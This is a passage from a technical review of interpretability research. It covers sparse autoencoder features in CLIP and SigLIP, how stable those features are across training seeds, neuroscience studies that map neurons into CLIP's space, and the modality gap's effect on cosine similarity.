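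One penalty is lower when the same feature is active throughout a region. For each feature, it squares the activations on the region's patches, adds them up and takes the square root. A single feature with activation 1 on all four patches of a region gives a penalty of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four features with activation 1 on one patch each give 4 in total. The other penalty is lower when different regions use different features. It adds up each feature's activations across regions and squares the sum. One feature with activation 1 in two regions gives a penalty of $(1+1)^2 = 4$, while two features with activation 1 in one region each give 2 in total.

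In one layer, the overlap between a feature's patches and the region of the matching concept rose from 0.516 to 0.594. The penalties apply only to images, yet the meanings that language models inferred from a feature's images and from its texts also agreed 3.1% more often on average. Part of the mismatch between images and words therefore seems to come from how researchers train SAEs. But Liao and colleagues compared meanings, not directions, so their result doesn't show whether CLIP has one direction for a concept or two.

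### Hierarchies and the "pool" example

Researchers have asked whether SAEs learn features in a hierarchy from general to specific, with "bird" above "chicken" and "chicken" above "rooster". Grandien and colleagues tested six types of SAE on embeddings from CLIP and two other vision encoders. Most SAEs don't produce a hierarchy by themselves, so the researchers built one from the activations, making one feature the parent of another if it was nearly always active when the other was. They used 500,000 images to build the hierarchy and another 500,000 to evaluate it.

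They judged the links between parent and child features by several criteria. A child should be more specific than its parent, which they measured by whether its images are more alike than the parent's. The children of one parent should resemble one another. The parent should be active whenever a child is, and usually at least as strongly. An active parent should tend to have an active child, and their strengths should rise and fall together. As a baseline, they computed the same measures for randomly chosen images, features or links where possible.

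The table shows the hierarchies found in CLIP, averaged over three training runs. A sixth type, based on matching pursuit, produced no hierarchy because it rarely activates similar features together.

| Type of SAE | Features in hierarchy | Parents | Greatest depth | Features at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 2,120 | 225 | 3.7 | 80 |
| Fixed groups of features | 974 | 168 | 2.7 | 3 |
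| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| Built-in two-level tree | 6,137 | 361 | 2.0 | 0 |

Only the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity, the type that Zaigrajew and colleagues introduced, had a substantial share of its features below the second level. Even in that SAE, the difference in specificity was clear only between the top two levels. The SAE with a built-in tree had 361 parent features with exactly 16 children each, but the children were usually no more specific than their parents.

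Ordinary top-k features did well on specificity and on the similarity of siblings. The comparison with the random baseline is more convincing for sibling similarity than for specificity. A feature that is active whenever another is active must fire at least about as often, and features that fire often tend to have more varied images. Parents would therefore tend to look more general than their children even if the link between them had no meaning. A fairer baseline would use random pairs of features with the same firing rates as the real parents and children.

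The weakest results concerned activation. Researchers call it absorption when a specific feature takes over part of a general one. If the direction for "rooster" already includes what roosters share with other birds, the SAE can reconstruct a rooster without the "bird" feature and use one fewer active feature. "Bird" then means something like "birds other than roosters". Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form, in which the general feature stays active but weakens as the specific one strengthens. A search for "bird" could return a feature that has the right direction but fails to activate on many birds. The pattern was similar in all three encoders, so the team attributes it mainly to how SAEs learn.

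The content of the hierarchies can, however, depend on the encoder. In the Matryoshka SAE trained on CLIP, a feature for "pool" has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, and billiards divides into two further groups. Grandien and colleagues trace this to CLIP's training on captions, where "pool" can mean the water or the game. The loss moves the embeddings of both kinds of photograph towards those of captions containing the word. If the text encoder gives those captions a common component, the photographs' embeddings acquire it too, and an SAE can learn it as a feature.

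A shared component of this kind differs from a resemblance between pictures. In the same SAE, angels appear among the birds, probably because both have wings and feathers, and a model that had never seen a caption could group them too. Swimming pools and ponds also look alike, since both contain water. Billiards tables look like neither, so they make it plausible that the word "pool" plays a role.

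This is only one example, and Grandien and colleagues don't report how many groups depend on a shared word. Swimming pools and billiards tables may also be grouped because they look alike, as both are flat rectangles in a uniform blue or green. A CLIP model trained only on German captions would be a good test, because German uses "Schwimmbad" for a swimming pool and "Billard" for the game. If the English word "pool" created the group, the group should disappear in that model.

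If the shared word "pool" is responsible, closeness in CLIP's space can reflect English vocabulary as well as what things are or how they look. This matters most when the units come from another model. An image classifier trained without text might have one neuron for swimming pools and another for billiards tables, and CLIP's space could place them closer together than anything in the classifier would justify.

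### Features that change with the random seed

Any map of SAE features shows the result of one training run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same language-model activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize the total cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

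By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features have clear meanings. One feature with no close partner responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. An SAE therefore misses interpretable features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of SAE features is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

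Older SAEs that penalize the total size of the code agreed more across random seeds than top-k SAEs did. Longer training increased the agreement, while larger dictionaries and a higher number of active features reduced it. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* found that larger SAEs learn some entirely new features alongside ones similar to those of smaller SAEs, so increasing the dictionary's size does more than divide the old features more finely.

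In embedding spaces like CLIP's, much of the instability in learned features between training runs comes from rare concepts. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with 4,096 features each on embeddings from SigLIP2, a model similar to CLIP. The average cosine between matched features was only 0.16. But among the 512 most active features of each run, which accounted for about 99% of the total activation, the average was 0.92. If those features kept the same partners in the full comparison, the other 3,584 had an average cosine of about 0.05, no better than for unrelated directions. Features for common concepts such as "red" recurred across runs, but coherent features for rare concepts such as "yaks" often didn't. The most active features also stayed much the same when the training data ranged from five images per text to five texts per image.

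Two features can have matching directions and still differ, because they can add that direction on different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in layers of DINOv2 and SigLIP, an earlier version of SigLIP2. Li separately removed the contributions of a feature and its closest match from another seed, then compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first feature's change.

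Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. No pairs passed when Li used an SAE with random decoder directions or shuffled the matches among trained features, so the passes reflect something the SAEs learned. To predict which pairs would pass, Li compared what the two features add at the layer itself, relative to the size of what the first one adds:

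$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is now the cosine between the two features' activations across image patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. The error limit for passing is 0.25. Two equally strong features with $c = 0.96$ and $\rho = 0.80$ have an error of 0.46, so they fail even though their directions almost coincide. If $\rho$ is 0.95 instead, the error is 0.18 and they pass.

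In the SigLIP2 dictionaries, seven out of eight features lay outside the stable group, so a map that gives every feature a point of the same size consists largely of points that another run might not reproduce. Papadimitriou and colleagues address this in their interactive map by drawing more active features as larger points. However, many of the most active features mainly distinguish images from texts, so much of what stands out on the map reveals little about meaning.

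Clusters may be more stable than the features in them. One SAE might divide dogs by breed and another by pose, but both would still have a group of features near "dog". A group that reappears in every run while its members change is evidence about that region of CLIP's space rather than about any particular feature. Grandien and colleagues found that the number of features and links in their hierarchies varied little between seeds, but the groups themselves could still have differed. To check whether a cluster is stable, researchers would have to match its features across several runs, or at least test whether each run puts features for the same images in the same region.

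A gap on the map near "yak" may also mean only that this run missed a feature that a run with a different seed would have found. Keeping only features that recur across runs would make the map more reliable, but it would remove many of the rare concepts that researchers might most want to find.

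## Clusters of recorded brain cells, tested on held-out images

Neuroscientists who compare recorded brain cells by meaning face many of the same problems as Shi and colleagues, including circular analysis, though brain cells don't depend on a random seed the way SAE features do. Some use controls that Shi and colleagues' plot lacks, such as held-out images, permutation tests and agreement between individuals.

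### Describing monkey neurons in words

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, studied 438 neurons in macaque V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input, and 205 in V4, an intermediate visual area. Because a monkey can't view a million images, they used a "digital twin" of each neuron, a network trained on recorded responses to predict how the neuron would respond to new images. They kept only neurons whose predicted and recorded responses to test images had a correlation above 0.4, which left 84% of the recorded neurons in V1 and 52% in V4.

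For each neuron, the researchers selected the 15 photographs with the highest predicted response from 1.2 million ImageNet images. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a multimodal language model, wrote detailed captions for these photographs and condensed them into a short hypothesis about what the neuron responds to. One V4 neuron, for example, seemed to respond most strongly to round, glossy, eye-like shapes.

Lad and colleagues then used an image generator to make pictures from each hypothesis, and rotated, shifted and rescaled them to find the strongest predicted response. For 96.1% of neurons in each area, the best picture's predicted response was above the 95th percentile for ImageNet photographs. Random photographs with the same adjustments reached that level for only about 8 to 9% of neurons. Hypotheses about what suppresses a neuron worked as well in V4 but much less well in V1. There, the pictures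 brought the predicted response below the 5th percentile for 56.6% of neurons, compared with 23.5% for random photographs.

This is a stronger test than checking a label against the images that produced it, because a wrong hypothesis should lead to pictures that fail the test. But the responses are the twins' predictions, and Lad and colleagues didn't show the new pictures to a monkey.

### Do the groups hold up on other images?

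Lad and colleagues also asked whether neurons that are similar in their activity are similar in words. They represented each neuron by an average over its top images in six spaces, none of which is CLIP's:

- the predicted activity of the whole population of neurons in response to the images
- embeddings of the images from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2
- embeddings of the captions from Qwen3, a language model
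- Qwen3 embeddings of the hypotheses
- DINOv3 embeddings of the pictures generated from the hypotheses
- the predicted neural activity in response to those pictures.

In each space they computed the similarity $S_{ij}$ of every pair of neurons, which gives 20,910 values for V4. They then measured how well two spaces $A$ and $B$ agree by correlating these values:

$$r_{AB} = \operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\big(S^A_{ij},\; S^B_{ij}\big).$$

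To avoid circularity, they clustered the neurons by activity using seven of the fifteen images and computed all the correlations from the other eight.

| Spaces compared | V1 | V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural activity and images | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Neural activity and captions | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Neural activity and hypotheses | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Neural activity and generated pictures | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Neural activity for original images and for generated pictures | 0.25 | 0.49 |
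| Images and captions | 0.67 | 0.67 |

To test whether the correlations could be due to chance, they shuffled the neurons' labels in one of the two spaces 10,000 times. In every comparison, 95% of the shuffled correlations were at or below 0.032, so chance can't explain the real ones.

Lad and colleagues write that V1 aligns less well with language than V4 does, but this holds only for the short hypotheses. V1 has the higher correlation for the detailed captions, perhaps because long captions preserve edges and textures that matter to V1 and that short hypotheses lose. The methods for the two areas also differed, with greyscale images for V1, colour images for V4, and different networks for the twins.

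The clusters found on the seven images only set the order of the rows and columns in the plotted similarity matrices, which doesn't affect $r_{AB}$. Splitting the images does make the plots more informative, because they show that neurons grouped on seven images still form visible blocks on the other eight. Lad and colleagues judge these blocks by eye, but $D$, the difference between within-cluster and between-cluster similarity, would measure them.

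A bigger problem is that the comparisons between original images, captions and neural activity all use the same eight images for each neuron. Suppose two neurons share four of their eight images, and different images are at right angles to each other in every space. The neurons' averages then have a cosine of 0.5 in every space because of the shared images alone. Even without shared images, DINOv3 and Qwen3 may place the same photographs close together. The two models would then also give similar results for imaginary neurons that were each assigned eight random photographs. Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal either effect, because it breaks the match between each neuron's images in the two spaces.

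Using four of the images in one space and the other four in the second would fix this. Imaginary neurons assigned random photographs would then show no agreement, while real neurons would still show some if their images had something in common.

### Concepts shared by several people

In *Finding Shared Decodable Concepts and Their Negations in the Brain*, Efird, Murphy and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of control, agreement between individuals, on brain scans of eight people who had each looked at up to 10,000 photographs. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels.

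For each person, Efird and colleagues trained a linear decoder to predict CLIP's embedding of a photograph from the voxels' responses. As in MICLIP, the loss is contrastive and each voxel's column of weights serves as its position in CLIP's space, so a voxel that only cancels noise can get a misleading position here too. They did reduce the influence of the random starting weights by training 50 decoders for each person and averaging them, which makes the random parts about seven times smaller if those parts are independent. They also chose reliable voxels using only the training data.

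They adapted DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that groups points in dense regions. In standard DBSCAN, a point can start or extend a cluster if it has enough neighbours within a set distance. They required these neighbours to include voxels from at least three other people, so every cluster contains voxels from at least four of the eight participants. The algorithm doesn't use the voxels' locations in the brain.

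Efird and colleagues interpreted each cluster by finding the test images whose decoded embeddings were closest to its centre, and those closest to the opposite direction. These are some of the clusters:

| Concept | Images closest to the centre | Images closest to the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Human and animal faces | People whose faces are hidden |
| Colour | Food and other colourful subjects | Greyscale photographs |
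| Legs | People and animals moving outdoors | People sitting at tables |
| Hands | People with visible hands | Animals without hands |
| Repetition | Several similar objects or animals | Single objects or individuals |
| Horizontal lines | Scenes with a strong horizon | Scenes with a strong vertical line |

The opposite images can change the interpretation of a cluster. The colour cluster's opposite images are all greyscale, and without them it looks like a food cluster.

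The voxels' locations are the best evidence that the clusters reflect something in the brain. The face cluster includes voxels from all eight people, mainly in an area that earlier experiments had linked to faces. Contiguous patches within one brain are weak evidence, since neighbouring voxels tend to have similar signals. But CLIP contains no information about anatomy, so it can't be the reason that similar concepts appear in similar places in different people.

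Requiring four participants also prevents noise in one person's scans from producing a cluster by itself. Each person saw mostly different photographs, so a few odd photographs are an unlikely cause too. But all eight decoders predict CLIP's embeddings of the same kind of photographs. If those embeddings vary mostly between outdoor sports and indoor food, many voxels in every brain could get vectors along that axis. Efird and colleagues don't report how many shared clusters the method finds when scans are randomly paired with photographs, so the number due to chance is unknown.

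### How much agreement would chance produce?

Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025), in *BrainExplore*, show why such a baseline matters. They used the same collection of scans but learned patterns from the fMRI responses alone, with SAEs and older methods. They matched patterns to concepts on half of the images and scored the matches on the other half.

For nine brain regions, they then compared the lists of concepts found in different people, measuring overlap as the number of concepts on every list divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap between pairs of people ranged from 0.67 to 0.84, but it was often similar when they assigned regions to people at random, so that one person's face area might be compared with another's scene area. Only two of the nine regions had significantly more overlap than the random assignments. A well-known face area, with an overlap of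 0.73, was not one of them.

Agreement among more people was a stricter test. Across all eight, the overlap in that face area fell to 0.42 but was now significant, as it was in five other regions. How much a requirement like "at least four of eight people" shows therefore depends on how often unrelated regions would meet it.

### New photographs of familiar things

Held-out images help rule out clusters that depend on particular photographs, but they may contain the same subjects as the training images. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) found this problem in the image collection that Efird and colleagues used. In a UMAP plot of CLIP's text embeddings, the photographs formed about 40 groups, such as giraffes, airplanes and tennis, and most groups contained both training and test images.

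UMAP can exaggerate groups, but Shirakawa and colleagues also tested the effect directly by removing a whole group, such as skiing, from the training data and then decoding scans of people looking at images of skiing. The decoded embeddings tended to fall into other groups, and the decoder never identified many of the removed groups. Efird and colleagues used different decoders, but these results suggest that success on held-out photographs can depend on whether the training data included the same subject.

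Things that usually occur together also do so in held-out images. The images for the "legs" cluster show people moving outdoors, while the opposite images show people sitting indoors, so the voxels might respond to movement or the setting rather than legs. Efird and colleagues say follow-up experiments should test such alternatives.

Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Specificity*, do this by editing a concept out of an image while keeping the rest. They also compare the image with related scenes, which for "person surfing" include a beach and a man fishing. For 260 concepts, they tested regions that an earlier method had chosen for their strong responses. More than 70% failed, because they didn't respond more strongly to the concept than to the most activating edits and related scenes. When Golbari and colleagues instead selected voxels by this difference, the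 failure rate on new images fell to 23%. The test is strict because it uses the hardest comparison images for each voxel, but most of the responses are a model's predictions, and AI models made and checked the edits.

### Features of different cell types

A third kind of control is to resample the data and see whether the result changes. Marin-Llobet, Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Can neurons speak?*, used this control when comparing three types of inhibitory neuron (PV, SST and VIP cells) in mice watching a film clip. They trained a network to predict CLIP's embeddings of the film from the neurons' electrical activity. They then passed the predictions for each cell type through an SAE trained on CLIP and looked for features that distinguished the cell types.

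The most distinctive features for PV cells respond to small rounded objects, those for SST cells to vehicles, and those for VIP cells to lighting and atmosphere. To check these results with a bootstrap, Marin-Llobet and colleagues drew 7,186 moments of the film at random, allowing repeats, and ranked the features again. Over 200 rounds, on average 18.4 of the 20 most distinctive features stayed the same for PV cells, 17.7 for SST cells and 19.3 for VIP cells.

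The features are therefore stable across moments of the film, but the bootstrap never resampled neurons or mice. The 33 VIP cells came from five mice, and none of those mice contributed PV or SST cells. If the probes were placed differently in the VIP mice than in the others, features caused by that difference would appear in every bootstrap round. The film also has only 900 frames, so many of the 7,186 moments are near-copies, which makes the features look more stable than they are. Resampling whole mice would be a better test, though with five or six mice per type, few features might pass it.

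Some of the differences between the three cell types may also come from poor predictions, because the types had only 73, 49 and 33 cells. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues used the same system to describe the film in words, groups of visual neurons needed about 30 to 100 cells to do better than a random caption.

A second check with CLIP's text encoder gave mixed support. The concept that best distinguished SST cells was "vintage car", which fits the first result. For PV cells it was "high contrast", which has little to do with small rounded objects, and for VIP cells it was "shop window", which is only loosely related to lighting.

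### Similarity still comes from a trained model

Adding more images, people or mice doesn't correct an error that CLIP makes every time. Marin-Llobet and colleagues use CLIP to decode the activity, define the features and check their meaning, so the same CLIP error can affect all three steps. In Efird and colleagues' study, if CLIP places two kinds of scene together because their captions use the same word, every participant's decoder learns from that arrangement.

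The studies that rely less on CLIP still depend on other models. Wasserman and colleagues' patterns come from brain responses, but many of those responses are predicted, for images that nobody saw in the scanner. Their concepts come from a captioning model, and CLIP is used to shortlist the concepts that might apply to each image. Lad and colleagues avoid CLIP, but the content of their captions depends on Gemini. They also point out that Gemini, the image generator and the network behind the V4 twins were all trained on images much like ImageNet's, so the models' outputs may match for reasons unrelated to the monkey's brain.

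Researchers could check the clusters without any of these models by showing the animals new images and recording whether neurons in the same cluster respond to the same ones. This would show whether the neurons belong together, but not whether the cluster's name is right.

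## Whether nearness in CLIP's space is nearness in meaning

A unit's neighbours in the shared space are a good guide to its meaning only if CLIP places things with similar meanings close together. It often does, which is why it can classify photographs by comparing them with class names. But the cosine similarity between two embeddings also depends on whether they come from images or texts, what else is in the images, and how the texts are worded.

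### Why images and texts lie apart

Researchers usually measure the modality gap by scaling every embedding to length 1 and taking the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. On captioned photographs, Mistretta and colleagues found a gap of 0.82 for two of OpenAI's CLIP models and 1.05 for SigLIP. These gaps are large, since two embeddings at a right angle are 1.41 apart.

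*On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) reviews several proposed causes of the modality gap. Liang and colleagues traced the gap to the encoders' random starting weights. In their account, an untrained encoder maps all its inputs into a narrow cone of directions, the cones of two encoders point different ways, and training fails to bring them together. Fahim and colleagues found that neither the starting weights nor differences between images and texts explain the gap.

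Mager and colleagues trained two image encoders, starting from identical weights, on altered copies of the same handwritten digits. The two sets of embeddings overlapped at first, but at a temperature of 0.01, about where CLIP's own training ends up, they separated as soon as training began. Since the encoders had the same starting weights and kind of data, the loss itself must be able to create a gap. Mager and colleagues explain that an encoder can reduce the loss by placing an image far from the wrong texts, which it can do by moving all images away from all texts. The loss does little to hold the two groups together, because adding the same amount to every image-text cosine leaves it unchanged.

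Fine-tuning CLIP with a loss that also compares some images with other images and some texts with other texts produced a smaller gap than fine-tuning it on the same data with the ordinary loss. The resulting model also classified images more accurately and matched photographs with captions about equally well.

Levi and Gilboa found that image and text embeddings lie on two separate ellipsoidal shells, which *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (Tran and Rossetto, 2025) describes as thin and centred away from the origin. All the embeddings on a shell therefore share a large component, the vector from the origin to the shell's centre, and differ only in their position around that centre.

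### What a shared offset does to cosines

Let $m$ be the shared component, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be what remains of two embeddings, both at a right angle to $m$. Their cosine is

$$\cos(m + r_1,\; m + r_2) = \frac{\|m\|^2 + r_1 \cdot r_2}{\sqrt{\|m\|^2 + \|r_1\|^2}\,\sqrt{\|m\|^2 + \|r_2\|^2}}.$$

Suppose two embeddings are $m + r_1$ and $m + r_2$, where $m$ is the offset they share and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the remainders. If all three vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the cosine between the embeddings is $1/2$, although they share only the offset. Subtracting $m$ from both, which researchers call centring, brings the cosine to 0. In practice researchers don't know $m$, so they subtract the average of many embeddings instead.

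The offset can change which units are nearest neighbours when their remainders differ in length. If all remainders had the same length, it would only compress the scale of the cosines. Suppose the offset has length 1, and two dog units have remainders of length 1 with a cosine of 0.6. The cosine between the units is then 0.80. Two blurred averages, which have little left besides the offset, might have remainders of length 0.3 at a right angle. Their cosine is $1/1.09 = 0.92$, which is higher than that of the dog units. After centring, the cosine is 0.6 for the dog units and 0 for the blurred averages.

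A blurred unit can also become a hub, a point that appears among the nearest neighbours of many others. If its remainder has length 0.3, its cosine with any unrelated ordinary unit is 0.68, while the cosine between two unrelated ordinary units is 0.5. An ordinary unit therefore has the blurred unit as its nearest neighbour unless its remainder has a cosine above 0.35 with that of another ordinary unit. Centring removes this advantage, but the direction of a short remainder may still be mostly noise, so the blurred unit's new neighbours may not mean much either.

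Comparing a unit with a word involves two offsets. If the unit is $m_I + r$ and the word is $m_T + s$, their dot product is

$$(m_I + r)\cdot(m_T + s) = m_I \cdot m_T + m_I \cdot s + r \cdot m_T + r \cdot s.$$

The first term is the same for every pair. The second raises the scores of certain words whatever the unit, and the third does the same for certain units whatever the word. Only the last depends on both the unit and the word. Suppose $r \cdot s$ is 0.05 for a dog unit and "dog" and 0.02 for the same unit and "object", while $m_I \cdot s$ is 0 for "dog" and 0.04 for "object". The totals are 0.05 and 0.06, so the unit gets the label "object", and a bus unit may get it too. Centring the units removes the second term, so the dog unit gets the label "dog". The third term matters when a researcher ranks units for a given word, and the null embedding in SemanticLens mainly corrects for it.

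Centring also has drawbacks. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, subtract the average embedding of a large, varied set of words from each text embedding before using it to find images. They warn that in some models this step is unnecessary or adds noise. The result also depends on which words are averaged. If they were all names of animals, subtracting their average would remove much of what animals have in common, and the embedding of "dog" would then represent what sets dogs apart from other animals.

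### Why closing the gap doesn't always help

Two papers from September 2026 show why removing the gap doesn't improve every use of the space, which suggests that the gap is more than a nuisance.

Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, studied five CLIP and SigLIP models. A single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image and the average text. They compared four ways of removing this gap on three tasks: classifying photographs, matching photographs with captions, and searching a mixed collection of images and texts. The table gives the change in each score. Classification is in percentage points, and the other two scores run from 0 to 1.

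| Operation | Classification accuracy | Matching captions (recall) | Mixed search (quality of the ranking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average offset along the direction | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete the whole component along the direction | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete the component, then rescale to length 1 | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract the full average of images or texts, then rescale | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

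The first operation changed 27% of the predicted classes. For a photograph $x$, a class name $t_c$ and the gap direction $v$, subtracting the images' average offset $\beta$ gives

$$(x - \beta v)\cdot t_c = x \cdot t_c - \beta\,(v \cdot t_c).$$

The correction is the same for every photograph but varies by class, because some class names lie further along $v$ than others. It turned 7.8% of predictions from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right. Rescaling causes a separate problem, because deleting a component leaves some embeddings shorter than others, and restoring their length raises the scores of the shortest ones most.

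Mixed search improved because it had hardly worked before. In a larger set of tests, where the right answer to an image was always a text and vice versa, the average score was 0.0002, because image searches returned other images first and text searches returned other texts first. Full centring raised the score to 0.24. On a map that contains both units and words, the nearest neighbours of "dog" might similarly all be other words, even if the target model has several good dog units.

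Even after full centring, images and texts still had measurably different distributions in 21 of the 23 combinations of model and dataset that Sharma and Saxena tested. Some of the differences involve meaning. *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes an output neuron in CLIP whose top images mostly show people in red, while its top texts are about couples cuddling and hugging. The neuron would be placed near "red clothes" based on its images but near "affection" based on its texts, and subtracting averages can't reconcile the two.

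In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) moved images and texts towards each other in small steps. They subtracted $\alpha g$ from each image and added it to each text, where $g$ is the average image minus the average text and $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the two averages coincide. Accuracy over ten datasets rose at first and then fell, although the gap kept shrinking.

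The cause is again a bonus that depends on the class. For a given photograph, the class-dependent part of the score shifts by $-\alpha\,(g \cdot t_c)$, so the class names furthest from the images along the gap gain most. At the strength with the lowest accuracy, 33,804 predictions went from right to wrong, and on average 67% of them went to just five classes in each dataset. Sato and colleagues call this concentration prediction-level hubness, to distinguish it from hubs among nearest neighbours. When they subtracted the bonus, predictions became less concentrated and accuracy partly recovered in most datasets, which is good evidence that the bonus helps cause the errors.

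The result concerns this simple shift, whereas a method that shrinks the gap by further training kept accuracy about the same or improved it. But a researcher who shifts unit embeddings towards the texts before labelling them could get the same kind of failure, with a handful of words becoming the labels for many units. Counting how many units receive each word before and after the shift would show whether this had happened.

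### The dispute over image-to-image similarity

Distances between units often depend on distances between images. A SemanticLens embedding is an average of image embeddings, so the cosine between two units depends on how close together CLIP places two sets of photographs. Mistretta and colleagues argue that cosines between image embeddings are unreliable because CLIP's training never compares two photographs directly. The argument also applies to MICLIP, whose loss compares an embedded activation vector with images and texts but never with another activation vector.

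To illustrate the problem, they take two captions that each have a cosine distance of $r$ (1 minus the cosine) from the same photograph. They state that the captions can be up to $2r$ apart. This bound is too low, because angles add up in this way and cosine distances don't. If each caption lies at an angle $\theta$ from the photograph, the angle between them can reach $2\theta$. Since $\cos\theta = 1 - r$, the largest possible distance for $r$ up to 1 is

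$$1 - \cos 2\theta = 2 - 2(1 - r)^2 = 2r(2 - r).$$

A photograph and its caption often have a cosine of only about 0.3 in CLIP, which is a cosine distance of $r = 0.7$. At that distance, two captions of the same photograph could be 1.82 apart, not 1.40. Correcting this error strengthens Mistretta and colleagues' case, since a single shared photograph constrains the captions even less than they claimed.

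To find out whether this freedom matters, they searched for similar images in two ways. In the ordinary way, they compared a query photograph's embedding with those of other photographs. In the other, they found an artificial word that, placed after "a photo of", gives a text embedding as close as possible to the query photograph's, and searched with that text embedding instead.

Over 15 datasets, conversion raised the average search score (mean average precision, which is 100 if all the right images come first) from 39.2 to 41.2 in a smaller CLIP model and from 52.0 to 55.3 in a larger one. The artificial word can't add information about the photograph, since it comes from the photograph's embedding alone. When Mistretta and colleagues used the same converted embeddings to classify images, so that texts were compared with texts, the smaller model's accuracy instead fell from 61.9% to 56.4%.

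Two further tests fit their explanation. Conversion raised the score by only 0.2 to 0.4 points in SLIP, a model similar to CLIP whose training adds pairs of altered copies of the same image. Conversion also stopped helping after they closed the modality gap by fine-tuning CLIP at a high temperature. But that fine-tuning also made ordinary search much worse, with a score of 27.0, compared with 39.3 after fine-tuning at the usual temperature.

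Their simplest demonstration used photographs of dogs and cats. They removed pictures until the phrases "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" sorted the rest perfectly. They then searched with each dog photograph and looked at as many top results as there were dogs in the collection. On average, about 27% of those were cats.

Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that each image has a cosine with a vast number of texts, not just one. Suppose the space has two dimensions and "cat" is the vector $(1, 0)$. Two images with a cosine of 0.8 with "cat" could be the same point, $(0.8, 0.6)$, or one could be at $(0.8, -0.6)$, in which case their cosine is only 0.28. A second text at $(0.6, 0.8)$ settles the matter, because its cosine with the first point is 0.96 and with the second is 0. In $d$ dimensions, with the vectors of $d$ texts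 as the rows of a matrix $T$ and their cosines with an image in a list $q$, the image's embedding is

$$x = T^{-1} q.$$

The image-text cosines therefore determine every image-image cosine. Herzog and Wang write that the texts only need to have different embeddings, but the matrix has an inverse only if those embeddings are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This requirement is unlikely to be an obstacle with millions of texts to choose from.

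By this argument, distances between images aren't arbitrary once the image-text cosines are fixed, but they may still be inaccurate, because small errors in those cosines can correspond to large differences between images. If the second text were at about $(1, 0.002)$, almost the same as "cat", its cosines with the two images would be 0.8012 and 0.7988. That difference would barely affect the training loss, yet the cosine between the images would still be 0.28. How well CLIP's training fixes a property of images therefore depends on how much the texts vary along that property.

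Herzog and Wang's experiments are a stronger challenge. They repeated the dog and cat test with DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images alone, so a lack of image-to-image training can't explain their scores. These models scored 81.8 and 84.3, while CLIP scored 87.1, so the low score is not specific to CLIP. Herzog and Wang think the query is ambiguous, since a photograph of a black dog on a sofa has much in common with one of a black cat on a sofa.

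They also offer a different explanation of why conversion to text helps. A single artificial word can hold little besides the main subject, so conversion may discard background and style. To test this, they found the directions along which the text embeddings of ImageNet's class names vary most, and compared images only along those directions. The table gives the average search scores on 13 datasets.

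| Model | Training compares images with images | Ordinary search | Query converted to text | Class-name directions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller | No | 41.6 | 42.9 | 49.0 |
| CLIP, larger | No | 53.7 | 57.0 | 61.3 |
| SigLIP | No | 57.2 | 60.0 | 62.8 |
| SLIP | Yes | 35.6 | 35.7 | 39.4 |
| SigLIP2 | Yes | 58.6 | not tested | 64.4 |

On average, the projection scored higher than conversion in every model. SigLIP scored lower with the projection (78.4) than with conversion (79.1) on a set of photographs of Paris, although Herzog and Wang say the projection did better on every dataset. The projection helped SigLIP2, which is trained with an image-to-image loss, as much as it helped SigLIP. The projection lowered CLIP's score by 2.3 points when the task was to find driving scenes with the same weather, and by 1.0 point when the task was to find scenes at the same time of day, as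 one would expect if it removes information about the background.

One result still favours Mistretta and colleagues. Conversion hardly changes SLIP's score, but if it helps CLIP by discarding the background, it should also help SLIP, as the projection does. SLIP differs from CLIP in more than its loss, so the result may have another cause. Herzog and Wang say their experiments don't strictly disprove misalignment, but the experiments do show that the existing evidence for it has a simpler explanation.

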